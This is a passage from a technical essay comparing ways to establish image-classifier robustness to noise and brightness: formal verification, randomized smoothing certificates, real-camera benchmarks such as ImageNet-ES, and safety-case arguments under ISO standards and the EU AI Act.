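If the answer is yes, the solver returns a value of b that causes the error. If it is no, the solver has proved that no value in the range causes the error, including values a grid would skip. This is possible because each ReLU neuron either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. Once the solver fixes which of these each neuron does, the network is linear and easy to check. The number of combinations can double with every neuron, so the solver has to discard large groups of them at once.

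To include brightness, Elboher and colleagues add one input neuron, b, and connect it to every pixel with weight 1. The solver may vary b but must hold the pixels at their values in x. The same extended network serves every image. Contrast is harder, because it multiplies:

x′ = μ + c·(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean pixel value, 0.2585, and c is the contrast factor. The solver handles only linear operations, so it cannot multiply two unknowns. The pixel differences x − μ are therefore fixed as weights and c is the only input, so every image needs its own network. For noise, the solver can change each pixel independently by up to ε. It can vary noise and brightness together, but there is no immediate way to combine noise with contrast.

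A proof for ±0.3 also covers ±0.2, and an error found within ±0.2 is also within ±0.3. Elboher and colleagues used this to avoid about 60% of the queries. They still set time limits of 6.25 hours per query and 80 hours per image, and 48 of the 1,145 images ran out of time in the noise and brightness tests.

| Change | Range | Images proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.1 | 1,073 of 1,097 (97.8%) |
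| Brightness | ±0.3 | 1,013 of 1,097 (92.3%) |
| Brightness | ±0.5 | 958 of 1,097 (87.3%) |
| Contrast factor | 0.9 to 1.1 | 1,103 of 1,145 (96.3%) |
| Contrast factor | 0.5 to 1.5 | 839 of 1,145 (73.3%) |
| Contrast factor | 0.1 to 1.9 | 241 of 1,145 (21.0%) |
| Noise | ±0.05 per pixel | 235 of 1,097 (21.4%) |
| Noise | ±0.1 per pixel | 14 of 1,097 (1.3%) |
| Noise and brightness | ±0.05 and ±0.3 | 100 of 1,097 (9.1%) |

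The brightness results are impressive. All 1,097 images have a definite answer at every range, and a shift of 0.5 is half the scale from black to white. The noise results are less complete. At ±0.05 the solver found errors for 325 images, and the detailed results list neither a proof nor an error for another 537, presumably because those queries timed out, so the share of robust images could be anywhere from 21% to 70%.

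Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness. In one sense this had to be so, because a brightness shift of up to 0.1 is one of the patterns that noise of up to 0.1 per pixel allows. No image can be robust to the noise and fail under the shift. The proof also covers a different noise range from the sweep. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.04, about a fifth of the pixels move by more than 0.05, so the proof covers practically none of the draws. The noise's σ would have to be about 0.015 (four grey levels) or less for at least half of the draws to stay within ±0.05 at all 1,024 pixels.

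The encoding also leaves out clipping. A solver could include it, since clip(z, 0, 1) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1). This would add at most 2,048 neurons to a network of 8,000 neurons.

The same construction extends to smooth, uneven brightness, such as a shadow that deepens across the image. Specialists in medical imaging call a smooth variation of this kind a bias field. Let u and v be a pixel's horizontal and vertical position, each running from −1 to 1, and add

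a₀ + a₁u + a₂v + a₃u² + a₄uv + a₅v²

to its value. The positions are known in advance, so the six coefficients can be six input neurons with fixed weights, and one extended network again serves every image. With a₁ = 0.2 and the rest zero, the image darkens by 0.2 at the left edge and brightens by 0.2 at the right. If the field multiplies the pixel values instead of adding to them, each image needs its own network, as with contrast. A proof over a range of coefficients covers every such shading at once, whereas a grid with seven values per coefficient would have 117,649 settings. The solver's work grows too, because it has six quantities to vary instead of one. Elboher and colleagues tested only uniform shifts.

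### Randomized smoothing

Levy and Perl put the limit of exact verification at a few thousand neurons, which is consistent with the timeouts on the Airbus network. Randomized smoothing works for much larger networks because it uses only their outputs. It turns a base model f into a smoothed model g, which runs f on many copies of an image, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common label.

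If f gives the winning label to at least a share p_A of the noisy copies, and any other label to at most p_B, then no change to the image with a length below R can alter the label that g returns:

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.32.

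The formula works because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new distributions largely overlap. Most of the votes stay the same, and a clear majority remains a majority. This holds no matter how irregular f is. In terms of the earlier example, the smoothed model is guaranteed to have a limit on its slope, though f may not have one.

The certificate applies to g, so a developer who certifies g but installs f has no certificate for the installed model. The certificate also rests on a sample, because nobody can compute p_A exactly. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) draws 1,000 noisy copies per image and uses the Clopper–Pearson lower limit for p_A, at 99.9% confidence. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) draws up to 100,000 at the same confidence. If each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being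 wrong, a test on 500 images yields at most 0.5 false certificates on average. The sample size also limits the radius R, which cannot exceed about 2.4σ with 1,000 draws or 3.8σ with 100,000, even if every copy gets the same label.

### Random noise and worst-case noise

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 changes each value by about 0.1, so the noise vector's typical length is 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. A smoothed model with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 draws can be certified only against changes of length 0.95 or less. Certifying a length of 39 would require σ above 10, which is ten times the range from black to white and would completely obscure the image.

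Yet models often label images correctly under random noise of length 39. Random noise spreads over all 150,528 directions and moves the image only about 0.1 in any one of them, including the direction that leads to an error. Worst-case noise lies entirely along that direction.

Suppose that a flat boundary separates the correct label from an error, at distance d from the image. Random noise crosses it with probability μ, where

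d = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

If σ = 0.1 and the model mislabels 1% of the noisy copies, d is 0.23. An error therefore lies about 170 times closer to the original image than the typical noisy copy does. A change of length d, spread evenly over all the values, is about a seventh of a grey level per value.

Real boundaries are not flat, but a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, whatever the shape of the error region, at least half of the noisy copies are as close to an error as they would be with a flat boundary. A model with 99% accuracy at σ = 0.1 therefore has errors within 0.23 of at least half of its noisy inputs. The formula allows a distance of 1 only if the model fails on at most about one noisy copy in 10²³.

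A good result under random noise is therefore no evidence of worst-case robustness at similar strength, and the absence of a worst-case certificate does not suggest that a model will fail in ordinary noise. The first group's argument that nobody chooses the noise in a dark photograph is strongest here and much weaker for brightness. A single number describes a uniform brightness shift, so there is no vast space of harmless alternatives to make a bad value unlikely.

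### Smoothing over brightness

Brightening every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 0.1 is also a change of length 39, far more than pixel-noise smoothing can certify directly. Li and colleagues solved this by randomising the brightness shift instead of the pixels. Their smoothed model runs the base model on many copies of the image, each with a brightness shift b drawn from a normal distribution, and returns the most common label. Two successive shifts add up to a single shift, so the formula for R applies unchanged, with R now measured in brightness.

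If σ = 0.3 and all the wrong votes go to one label, certifying every shift from −0.4 to 0.4 requires Φ⁻¹(p_A) to be at least 0.4/0.3, or p_A to be at least about 91%. That is enough to cover the whole range because the smoothed model takes a vote, and moving the starting brightness by up to 0.4 cannot overturn so large a majority. Without the vote, being right on 91% of random shifts would not normally prove anything about each shift in the range.

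Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once with some other parameter. Brightness, contrast and Gaussian blur are resolvable, but rotation is not, because each rotation has to estimate pixel values between the old ones, and the small errors accumulate. Korzh and colleagues extended the method to arbitrary combinations of resolvable transformations. They bound how fast the smoothed model's score can change as the parameters change, and add up that bound along a path from the original image to the altered one. For many combinations they compute the bound numerically from samples. They report that the resulting error is insignificant with enough samples, but this step is still an approximation in what is meant to be a proof.

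*GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) covers effects that have no simple formula, such as defocus blur. It trains a second network to imitate the effect and derives a certificate for the imitation. If the imitation is never off by more than ε, the radius for the real effect is at least R(1 − Aε), where A depends on the imitating network. The proof needs ε to bound the error for every image and parameter value. Measuring the error only on samples would leave other values uncovered, which is the problem the proof was meant to solve.

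All three papers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed model labels correctly with a certificate for the whole range.

| Source and images | Range covered | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, ImageNet | Brightness ±0.4 | 70.0% |
| Li and colleagues, ImageNet | Brightness ±0.4, contrast ±40% | 61.4% |
| Korzh and colleagues, ImageNet | Brightness ±0.4 | 69% |
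| Korzh and colleagues, ImageNet | Brightness ±0.2, movement up to 56 pixels each way | 46% |
| Korzh and colleagues, ImageNet | Brightness ±0.1, contrast ±5%, movement up to 3 pixels each way, slight blur | 20% |
| Hao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Brightness and contrast ±40% | 82.5% |
| Hao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Defocus blur | 25.0% |

When only brightness varies, a fine grid and a proof can give almost the same number, although only the proof establishes that they agree. In experiments by Li and colleagues, an ordinary ImageNet classifier got 74.4% of clean images right, but only 19.6% when an attacker tried random brightness shifts within ±0.4. A cleverer search lowered the figure to 18.4%, so the random trials had already found nearly all the failures, as one would expect with only one number to vary. The smoothed model scored 70.4% under the cleverer search, and its certified accuracy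 was 70.0%. On a test set of 500 images, that difference leaves at most two that might fail at some shift the search missed.

Certified accuracy falls quickly when several changes combine, even if each is mild. The 20% in the table covers brightness shifts of only ±0.1. Korzh and colleagues attribute some of their low results to over-smoothing, where a wide range of contrast changes and movements often leaves the correct label with less than half of the votes, so their method cannot certify the image.

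### Proving the gaps in a grid

For transformations that are not resolvable, researchers test the smoothed model on a grid of closely spaced settings and calculate the furthest the image can move between each setting and its neighbours. If that distance is below the certified radius at every setting, the certificates overlap and cover the whole range, including the values between grid points. Li and colleagues certified 30.4% of ImageNet test images in this way for all rotations up to 30° in either direction.

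Under the same approach, with pixel-noise smoothing at σ = 0.25 and 100,000 unanimous votes, each brightness setting covers image changes of length up to 0.95. On a 224 × 224 colour image, that is a brightness shift of about 0.0025 in either direction, so covering −0.3 to 0.3 takes more than 120 settings, compared with seven in the sweep. The approach also allows for clipping, because clipping never moves two images further apart.

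In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to car detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. They certified the detectors against changes in the angle and distance of a car ahead, not brightness or noise, using 62 scenarios from the CARLA simulator for each type of change. For angles from −30° to 30°, they used steps of 0.1° and 1,000 noisy copies per step, at an overall confidence of 95%. This took 600,000 detector runs per scenario, on images of only 64 × 87 pixels. The proof assumes that within each step the image never moves further than it does at the ends of the step. Huang and colleagues check this empirically but do not prove it, which leaves a small gap in the proof for values within each step.

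In the reported results, FocalsConv has certified detection in 100% of scenarios, but a certified overlap of at least 0.5 between the predicted and true boxes in none. CLOCs has that certified overlap in 53.23% of scenarios, but certified detection in only half. A car needs to both detect a vehicle ahead and locate it, and neither detector has high certified scores for both.

### Objections and replies

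Critics point out that a proof applies to one image at a time. The 1,013 proofs for the Airbus network at ±0.3 do not cover new images of aircraft. To claim that the network will classify about 75% of future images correctly and robustly (1,013 of all 1,342), Airbus would need a random sample of images from future operation and a confidence interval, just as a tester using a sweep would. A proof therefore replaces sampling over brightness but not over scenes. Supporters can answer that a smoothed model can compute a radius for each new image in service and warn the operator when it is small, although the radius shows only that the label is stable, not that it is correct.

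The main practical complaint is still that these methods scale poorly. Exact solvers have handled an 8,000-neuron network on thumbnail images, but some queries took hours. Smoothing works with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but it has to run the model on many noisy copies of each image at the time of use. Korzh and colleagues needed 2.7 seconds per image to certify 500 images for brightness and contrast, while a car's camera may deliver 30 images a second. A system that needed only a label could use far fewer noisy copies, and Huang and colleagues argue that the slow certification happens before deployment. Each label would still take several runs of the model instead of one, and a certificate obtained beforehand would cover only the images used to obtain it.

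Smoothing can also reduce accuracy. On the brightness corruption of CIFAR-10-C, a small-image version of the ImageNet-C benchmark, Hao and colleagues measured 72.1% accuracy for their model and 71.8% for Li and colleagues' model. AugMix, a training method that offers no certificate, reached 82.4%. A buyer who expects ordinary changes in brightness might reasonably prefer the uncertified model. The comparison reverses for the five other corruptions Hao and colleagues tested, most sharply for pixelation, where AugMix scored 50.9% and their model 76.7%.

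The complaint that certified ranges are too narrow is fair for pixel noise and for combined changes, but not for brightness alone, where the certified range of ±0.4 goes beyond the range tested in the sweep.

Any error in the formula also carries over to the proof. The brightness method of Li and colleagues requires that two shifts in a row equal a single combined shift, and with clipping they do not. A pixel at 0.8 that brightens by 0.3 stops at 1, and darkening it by 0.3 then gives 0.7 instead of 0.8. Researchers can repair some of these mismatches. Korzh and colleagues mention an earlier method for contrast and gamma correction that accounts for the rounding of pixel values to 8 bits. Supporters of proofs reply that a sweep depends on a formula just as much and proves less about it. They can also enlarge the set of changes the proof covers, for example by letting noise and brightness vary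 together, in the hope that it includes whatever the camera really does. But fewer images can then be proved robust. In the Airbus results, the number drops from 1,013 for brightness changes of ±0.3 to 100 when each pixel may also vary by 0.05.

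## The view that robustness must be shown with real light and real cameras

In the 35-setting example, the classifier got 93.0% of the photographs right at σ = 0.04 and b = −0.2. This accuracy is simulated, and the third group counts it as evidence only if it predicts how the model handles pictures a camera takes in dim light. A proof doesn't satisfy them either, because it covers only the software's formula.

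Proponents of this view ask for a captured-image test, in which a physical camera photographs labelled scenes under the light and camera settings in question. They argue partly from physics, since darkening a well-exposed picture keeps detail that a camera short of light never records. But they rely mostly on experiments that compared the same models' results on altered and unaltered images.

### Effective robustness

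In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. For some conditions they altered existing images, for example with the ImageNet-C corruptions, and for the rest they used unmodified images from new sources. One of these sources, ImageNetV2, is a set of new photographs collected by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set. People label the two sets about equally well, but all 78 of the standard models did worse on the new one.

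A model that is more accurate on ordinary images is usually more accurate on new ones too, which makes it hard to tell whether a training method has added any robustness. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the original images and 75% on the new ones, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both sets but loses 14 points where the first loses 5. To separate the two effects, they fitted a line through the standard models that predicts accuracy on the new images from accuracy on the original ones. (They fitted it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because the points then lie closer to a straight line.) The effective robustness of a model f is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

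ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the original images, acc₂ is accuracy on the new ones, and β is the fitted prediction. If the line predicts 70% and the model scores 72%, ρ is 2 points.

A training method can raise ρ while making the model less accurate on both sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, τ = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), where f′ is the model trained with the method and f is the same model trained without it. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained models had an average ρ of 6.7 points. The ResNet-50 models among them had an average τ of −8.5 points, which means they were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same models with ordinary training.

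Most methods that helped on altered images helped little on new photographs. Among models with special training, effective robustness to the corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, two methods that distort the training images, averaged 58.3% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 41.6% for the ordinary version. With this training, the model's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose only from −0.8 to −0.1 points.

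The results for single corruptions matter more for a noise and brightness sweep. On ImageNet-C's published files, robustness to ImageNetV2's new photographs had a correlation of 0.56 with robustness to brightness changes and 0.08 with robustness to Gaussian noise. These correlations fell to 0.34 and −0.01 when Taori and colleagues applied the corruptions directly, without first saving the images as compressed files. Robustness to brightness changes was therefore a fair sign of robustness to new photographs, but robustness to noise was not. However, training on brightness changes did not make models more robust to new photographs, so something else about the models that handled brightness changes well may explain the correlation.

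Training on far more data was the main exception, but the gains were small. In the best case, it cut the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

This study is often cited as evidence against synthetic tests, and it gives good reason to doubt that robustness transfers automatically. But nobody controlled the light or the camera settings in its new photographs, so it doesn't provide an estimate of what happens in dim light.

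### ImageNet-ES

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, did control the light and the camera. They took 2,000 pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and displayed each one on a large screen in a darkened room. A camera photographed the screen with two ceiling lamps on and again with them off. Under each light it took five shots with auto exposure, where the camera picks its own settings, and then worked through a grid of manual settings for three controls:

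- ISO, the sensitivity to light. Higher values brighten the picture but can add noise.
- Shutter speed, the time for which the sensor collects light.
- Aperture, the width of the lens opening.

The grid had three values of each control, or 27 combinations, for the 1,000 test pictures. It had four values of each, or 64 combinations, for the other 1,000 pictures, which Baek and colleagues set aside for validation and training. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 captures.

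An ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 86.3% of the original test pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 32.2% on the auto-exposure captures and averaged 50.2% over all the manual settings. The manual average includes many pictures that are far too dark or too bright, because exposure varies by a factor of about 160,000 between the darkest and brightest combinations. At the best manual setting, the model scored 80.1%. Photographing a screen therefore lowers this model's accuracy by only about six points at a suitable exposure, so most of the loss under auto exposure must come from the exposure itself.

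Oddly, auto exposure did worse than an average over many bad settings. Baek and colleagues point out that camera makers design auto exposure to please people, which may not be what a model needs. The set-up may also have contributed, since a camera in a dark room can overexpose a bright screen.

### Better on ImageNet-C, no better on captured images

In the most telling experiment for the third group, Baek and colleagues tried to make a ResNet-50 more robust. They fine-tuned it (continued its training) on the originals of the 1,000 validation pictures, then repeated this with different image alterations, and with captured images in place of half the originals. The scores below are for the test pictures, which the model had not seen.

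| Images used for fine-tuning | Originals | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals, with cropping, resizing and flipping | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| The same, plus simple colour changes | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| The same, plus DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Half captured, with cropping, resizing and flipping | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Half captured, with all the alterations | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

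With all the software alterations, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 51.0% to 57.4%, while accuracy on captured images fell from 49.6% to 49.1%. A developer who tested only on ImageNet-C would have reported clear progress. Transfer was also poor in the other direction. Fine-tuning on captured images added 6.2 points on captured images but only 0.8 on ImageNet-C.

The half-point drop may be chance, because Baek and colleagues report one figure per recipe, with no interval or repeated runs. The contrast between the 6.4-point gain on one test and the lack of any gain on the other is harder to dismiss. The captured images used for fine-tuning also came from the same camera and room as the test captures, so their advantage would probably shrink with a different camera.

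Another result in the same paper suggests that software alterations can help with captured images. A ResNet-50 that had DeepAugment and AugMix in its full training, not just in fine-tuning, scored 53.3% under auto exposure, 21 points more than the ordinary ResNet-50. Baek and colleagues list a larger training set for that model, so the extra data may explain some or all of the difference. The fine-tuning experiment is the cleaner comparison, but it used only 1,000 pictures, and distorted images may need longer training to have an effect. It shows that software alterations can fail to help with captured images, but whether they usually fail is still unknown.

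### Printed pictures and larger models

A screen gives off its own light, so the lamps in the room hardly affect how it looks. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with the same 1,000 test pictures printed on A4 sheets. They varied the strength and direction of two lamps to light the prints in six ways, and kept the 27 manual settings and five auto-exposure shots. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, contains 192,000 captures.

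Accuracy fell much further, from an average of 90.7% over 12 models on the originals to 59.8% on the screen and 34.2% on the prints, both under auto exposure. The table gives the results for six of the models. The screen figures come from the 2024 paper and the print figures from the 2025 paper.

| Model | Originals | Screen, auto exposure | Screen, all manual settings | Screen, best manual setting | Prints, auto exposure |
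|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% | 17.6% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0% | 53.3% | 61.4% | 84.0% | 36.2% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.3% | 62.0% | 66.2% | 86.8% | 33.6% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% | 30.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% | 45.5% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% | 62.8% |

The last two models learned from far more images than ImageNet contains. OpenCLIP-h used about two billion captioned images, and DINOv2-g used 142 million curated ones. Taori and colleagues had found only small gains from extra data, but the gains here look much larger. SwinV2-B and DINOv2-b, a smaller version of DINOv2-g, have about the same number of parameters and similar scores on the originals (92.0% and 93.6%), but DINOv2-b scored 74.5% on the screen under auto exposure, 14 points more than SwinV2-B. The results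 from larger pretrained models therefore weaken the claim that nothing helps with real images, but testing is still necessary because even DINOv2-g, the best of them, lost 32 points on the prints.

With the prints, auto exposure beat the average over manual settings for all 12 models, which suggests that the glowing screen was at least partly responsible for the odd result in the first dataset. However, ResNet-50 gets only 63.1% of the printed pictures right even if one uses the correct labels to pick the best of the 27 captures of each. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the printing rather than the light, and the experiment does not separate the two.

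Baek and colleagues built the second dataset to test a method called Lens, which photographs a scene at several settings and keeps the picture that gives the model its highest confidence. With all 27 settings available, Lens raised average accuracy on the prints from 34.2% to 59.8% without changing the models. A claim that a model works in dim light is therefore incomplete without a description of how the camera sets its exposure, and a sweep over σ and b does not include this information.

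The workshop paper *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used both datasets to test CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The chosen version scored 87.6% on Tiny-ImageNet, 49.0% on the screen under auto exposure and 37.7% on the prints. The paper also tested seven methods that adapt such a model to each new picture using altered copies of it. Adding software changes of hue, saturation and brightness to those copies lowered accuracy in 13 of 14 comparisons. The best of the seven methods reached 58.2% on the screen and 41.7% on the prints.

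Changing the camera's exposure worked much better. Im and colleagues took all 27 manual shots, kept the five whose internal features were closest to those of ordinary ImageNet pictures, and chose the label by a vote among the model's predictions on altered copies of these five. This reached 87.9% on the screen and 67.3% on the prints. Most of the gain came from finding a good exposure, since a single well-chosen shot with the same number of altered copies reached 86.9% and 66.7%. If the camera didn't record the detail, changing the brightness of the file afterwards seems to help little.

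### Objections to captured-image tests

The first objection is that these datasets are not very real either. Baek and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that a picture on a screen does not interact with light as a solid object does. A printed picture reflects the room's light, but a flat sheet 28 centimetres from the lens still has no shadows, depth or movement of its own. A photograph of a photograph also retains any noise and processing from the first camera.

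The evidence is also narrow. Both test sets show the same 1,000 pictures, five for each of 200 classes, and the same model of camera took all the captures. A supporter of sweeps could fairly say that the results apply only to one camera in one small dark room. All three papers come from one research group at Seoul National University and its collaborators. The scores are for image classification, so they don't show how well an object detector in a car would perform.

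The usual practical objection to real captures is that they take too long. The one-second pause that Baek and colleagues left between settings adds up to about 50 hours over the 182,000 manual captures in ImageNet-ES, while software could alter the same 2,000 pictures in minutes. However, a tester who cares about a single condition needs only about 400 independent scenes to estimate an accuracy near 90% to within about three points, with 95% confidence. Covering all 35 settings separately at that precision would take about 14,000 photographs. People who build safety arguments favour a method that needs fewer, using a small number of real photographs to correct the accuracy measured in simulation.

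The best-supported objection is that Taori and colleagues judged synthetic tests by a poorly chosen collection of corruptions. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) measured how much training on one of 40 corruptions helps with another, and used the results to sort the corruptions into six categories, including blurs, lighting changes, colour distortions and fine-grained artefacts such as noise. They then assembled thousands of test suites at random and measured how well each predicted the accuracy that 21 models lose on five sets of unaltered images.

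Suites with three corruptions from each of the six categories had an average correlation of 0.75 with the real losses. Suites of six corruptions from only two categories averaged 0.67, and the established suites, ImageNet-C and its companion ImageNet-P, averaged about 0.70 at best. Suites did better when they covered more categories and covered them evenly. A sweep over noise and brightness covers two of the six categories with one corruption each, which is less coverage than any suite Laugros and colleagues tried. They also found that a model's losses under corruptions from different categories have an average correlation of only 0.10, so a good result for noise is very weak evidence of a good result for brightness.

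These correlations are much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, mainly because the two groups measured different things. Laugros and colleagues correlated plain losses of accuracy. Strong models tend to lose less on every test, which by itself produces a correlation. Taori and colleagues first removed whatever ordinary accuracy predicts. A buyer choosing between finished models can reasonably use the plain losses, but a developer who wants to know whether a training method will help with real images needs the stricter measure. The five sets of real images include sketches and artworks, and none varies light or camera settings in a controlled way, so the 0.75 is not direct evidence about dim light.

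Defenders of ImageNet-C also have some evidence. Laugros and colleagues cite earlier work in which robustness to synthetic blur was a good predictor of robustness to real blur. Hendrycks, first author of the ImageNet-C paper, later helped develop DeepAugment and reported that it improved accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Taori and colleagues checked this and found that the best model trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. Robustness therefore does transfer from synthetic to real images in some cases, depending on the corruption and the kind of real image.

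### From many models to one

Suppose that, across many models, losses in a sweep and losses on captured images have a correlation of r. A tester who has only the sweep result for a new model can use it to predict the loss on captured images. If those losses have a standard deviation of s across models, the typical error of the prediction is

s · √(1 − r²)

With r = 0.75, the error is 66% of s, so the sweep removes about a third of the uncertainty. It removes only about 3% when r = 0.24, because the error is then 97% of s.

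Correlation also doesn't measure any loss that all models share. If every model scored exactly 30 points lower in real dim light than in simulation, the two sets of scores would have a correlation of 1, but a tester who used simulated accuracy to estimate real accuracy would be wrong by 30 points each time. The ImageNetV2 results were similar. Accuracy on the original images predicted accuracy on the new ones almost perfectly, but the standard models all scored lower on the new ones.

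Across the 11 models that Baek and colleagues tested in 2024, accuracy on the originals and accuracy on the screen under auto exposure have a correlation of 0.88, which most researchers would call strong. A straight line through the 11 points predicts 57% accuracy on the screen for a new model that scores 90% on the originals, with a 95% prediction interval from about 38% to 76%. Even that interval assumes the new model is a random draw from the same population. The correlation is good enough to suggest which of two very different models to try first, but it would be useless for deciding whether one model meets a threshold of 90%.

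All of these figures are averages over many pictures, and often over many settings. With the lamps on, ResNet-50 scored 79.0% over its five best manual settings and 4.5% over its five worst, in the same room and with the same pictures. A tester cannot use a correlation across models to determine where in that range a particular camera setting falls; someone has to take the photographs to find out.

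## The view that a sweep is one piece of evidence in a safety argument

A delivery van stops for a pedestrian only if the camera records her, the detector finds her, the control software acts on the detection and the tyres grip the road. People who build safety arguments, or safety cases, start from this chain of events. They break the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. They think nobody can certify a perception model on its own, whether by a sweep, a proof or real photographs, because the tolerable error rate depends on where the system operates and what happens after an error.

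For the van, the argument would have to establish at least the following:

- The operational design domain (ODD) is defined, meaning the roads, weather and light in which the van may drive itself.
- The test images represent those conditions in the right proportions.
- The detector finds pedestrians often enough in those conditions.
- The van stops in time despite the detector's remaining errors.
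- The operator would notice if the conditions or the detector's performance changed.

A sweep is evidence about how often the detector finds pedestrians when noise and brightness change. It does not cover glare, blur or many other conditions. It also does not test the brakes, and it cannot show how often the van will drive in the dark.

### What standards and laws require

ISO 26262, the basic safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with hazards from malfunctions. A detector can miss a pedestrian at dusk without malfunctioning, since every part can work as designed and still not be good enough. ISO 21448 covers this case. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes it as a framework for arguing that a vehicle avoids unreasonable risk from such insufficiencies. The standard calls for design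 measures, verification and validation, and further work once the vehicle is in use. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts and extends both standards for AI components. A sweep is one verification activity, so a manufacturer who presented nothing else would leave most of this work undone.

ISO 34502 (2022) covers scenario tests for automated driving. It groups critical scenarios by whether the disturbance affects perception, surrounding traffic or vehicle control. Noise and low light belong to the perception group, along with many disturbances that a sweep does not include.

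ISO/IEC 24029-2, on the robustness of neural networks, is the standard closest to the subject of a sweep, but it concerns a different kind of evidence. It sets out how to select, apply and manage formal methods that prove robustness properties (ISO/IEC, 2023), such as stability, which is whether the output stays the same when the input changes within a defined domain. A sweep only samples that domain. The standard provides a methodology for people who use formal methods, but does not require proofs from anyone else.

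In its 2024 guidance on machine learning in aviation, EASA asks applicants to verify that a trained model is stable across its ODD and robust in adverse conditions. These checks are part of a longer process that also covers the requirements, the data and the training. A sweep could contribute to the checks on the model but could not replace the rest of the process.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust and to perform consistently throughout their life. It does not prescribe a noise or brightness test. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 15 does not apply directly to vehicles or aircraft, but the EU is to take its requirements into account when it writes new rules under the existing vehicle and aviation laws. A car maker therefore has no direct duty under Article 15 that a sweep could meet.

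### Weighting by operating conditions

Even an accurate table of results can give the wrong overall figure if the test conditions occur in the wrong proportions. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a classifier that gets 95% of cat pictures and 85% of dog pictures right. The seller has promised 90% accuracy in Germany, and the customer hires two testers. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94%. The other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy in use is

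(4 × 95% + 3 × 85%) / 7 = 90.7%

Both testers measured correctly, yet the classifier passes one test and fails the other. Both would have reported 90.7% if they had weighted their results by the real proportions.

Weighting corrects the figure but makes it less precise, as Wiesbrock warns. The first tester's dog score comes from only 100 pictures, and it now counts for three sevenths of the total. The 95% margin on the weighted result is about ±3.1 points, compared with ±1.8 for 1,000 pictures drawn at random from the German population. The weighted result is therefore about as precise as one from 340 random pictures.

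The same weighting works for the 35 settings. Suppose again that the classifier scores 95% at 30 of them and averages 70% over the five darkest. If the camera spends a share w of its time at the darkest level, accuracy in use is

0.95 × (1 − w) + 0.70 × w = 0.95 − 0.25w

The classifier reaches a 90% threshold only if w is at most 20%. If a van spends 5% of its working hours in that light in June and 40% in December, its accuracy would fall from 93.8% to 85%. The plain average of the table, 91.4%, sets w to one seventh only because the tester chose seven brightness values.

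Noise makes this worse, because a camera in dim light usually amplifies its signal and the noise with it. Suppose the 70% is the average of 86%, 80%, 72%, 62% and 50% at the five noise strengths. If 10% of the dark images have σ = 0.04, 30% have 0.06 and 60% have 0.08, accuracy in the dark is 55.8%. A van that spends 20% of its time in the dark then scores 87.2% overall and fails. The tester therefore needs to know how often darkness and each noise strength occur together, not only how often each occurs separately.

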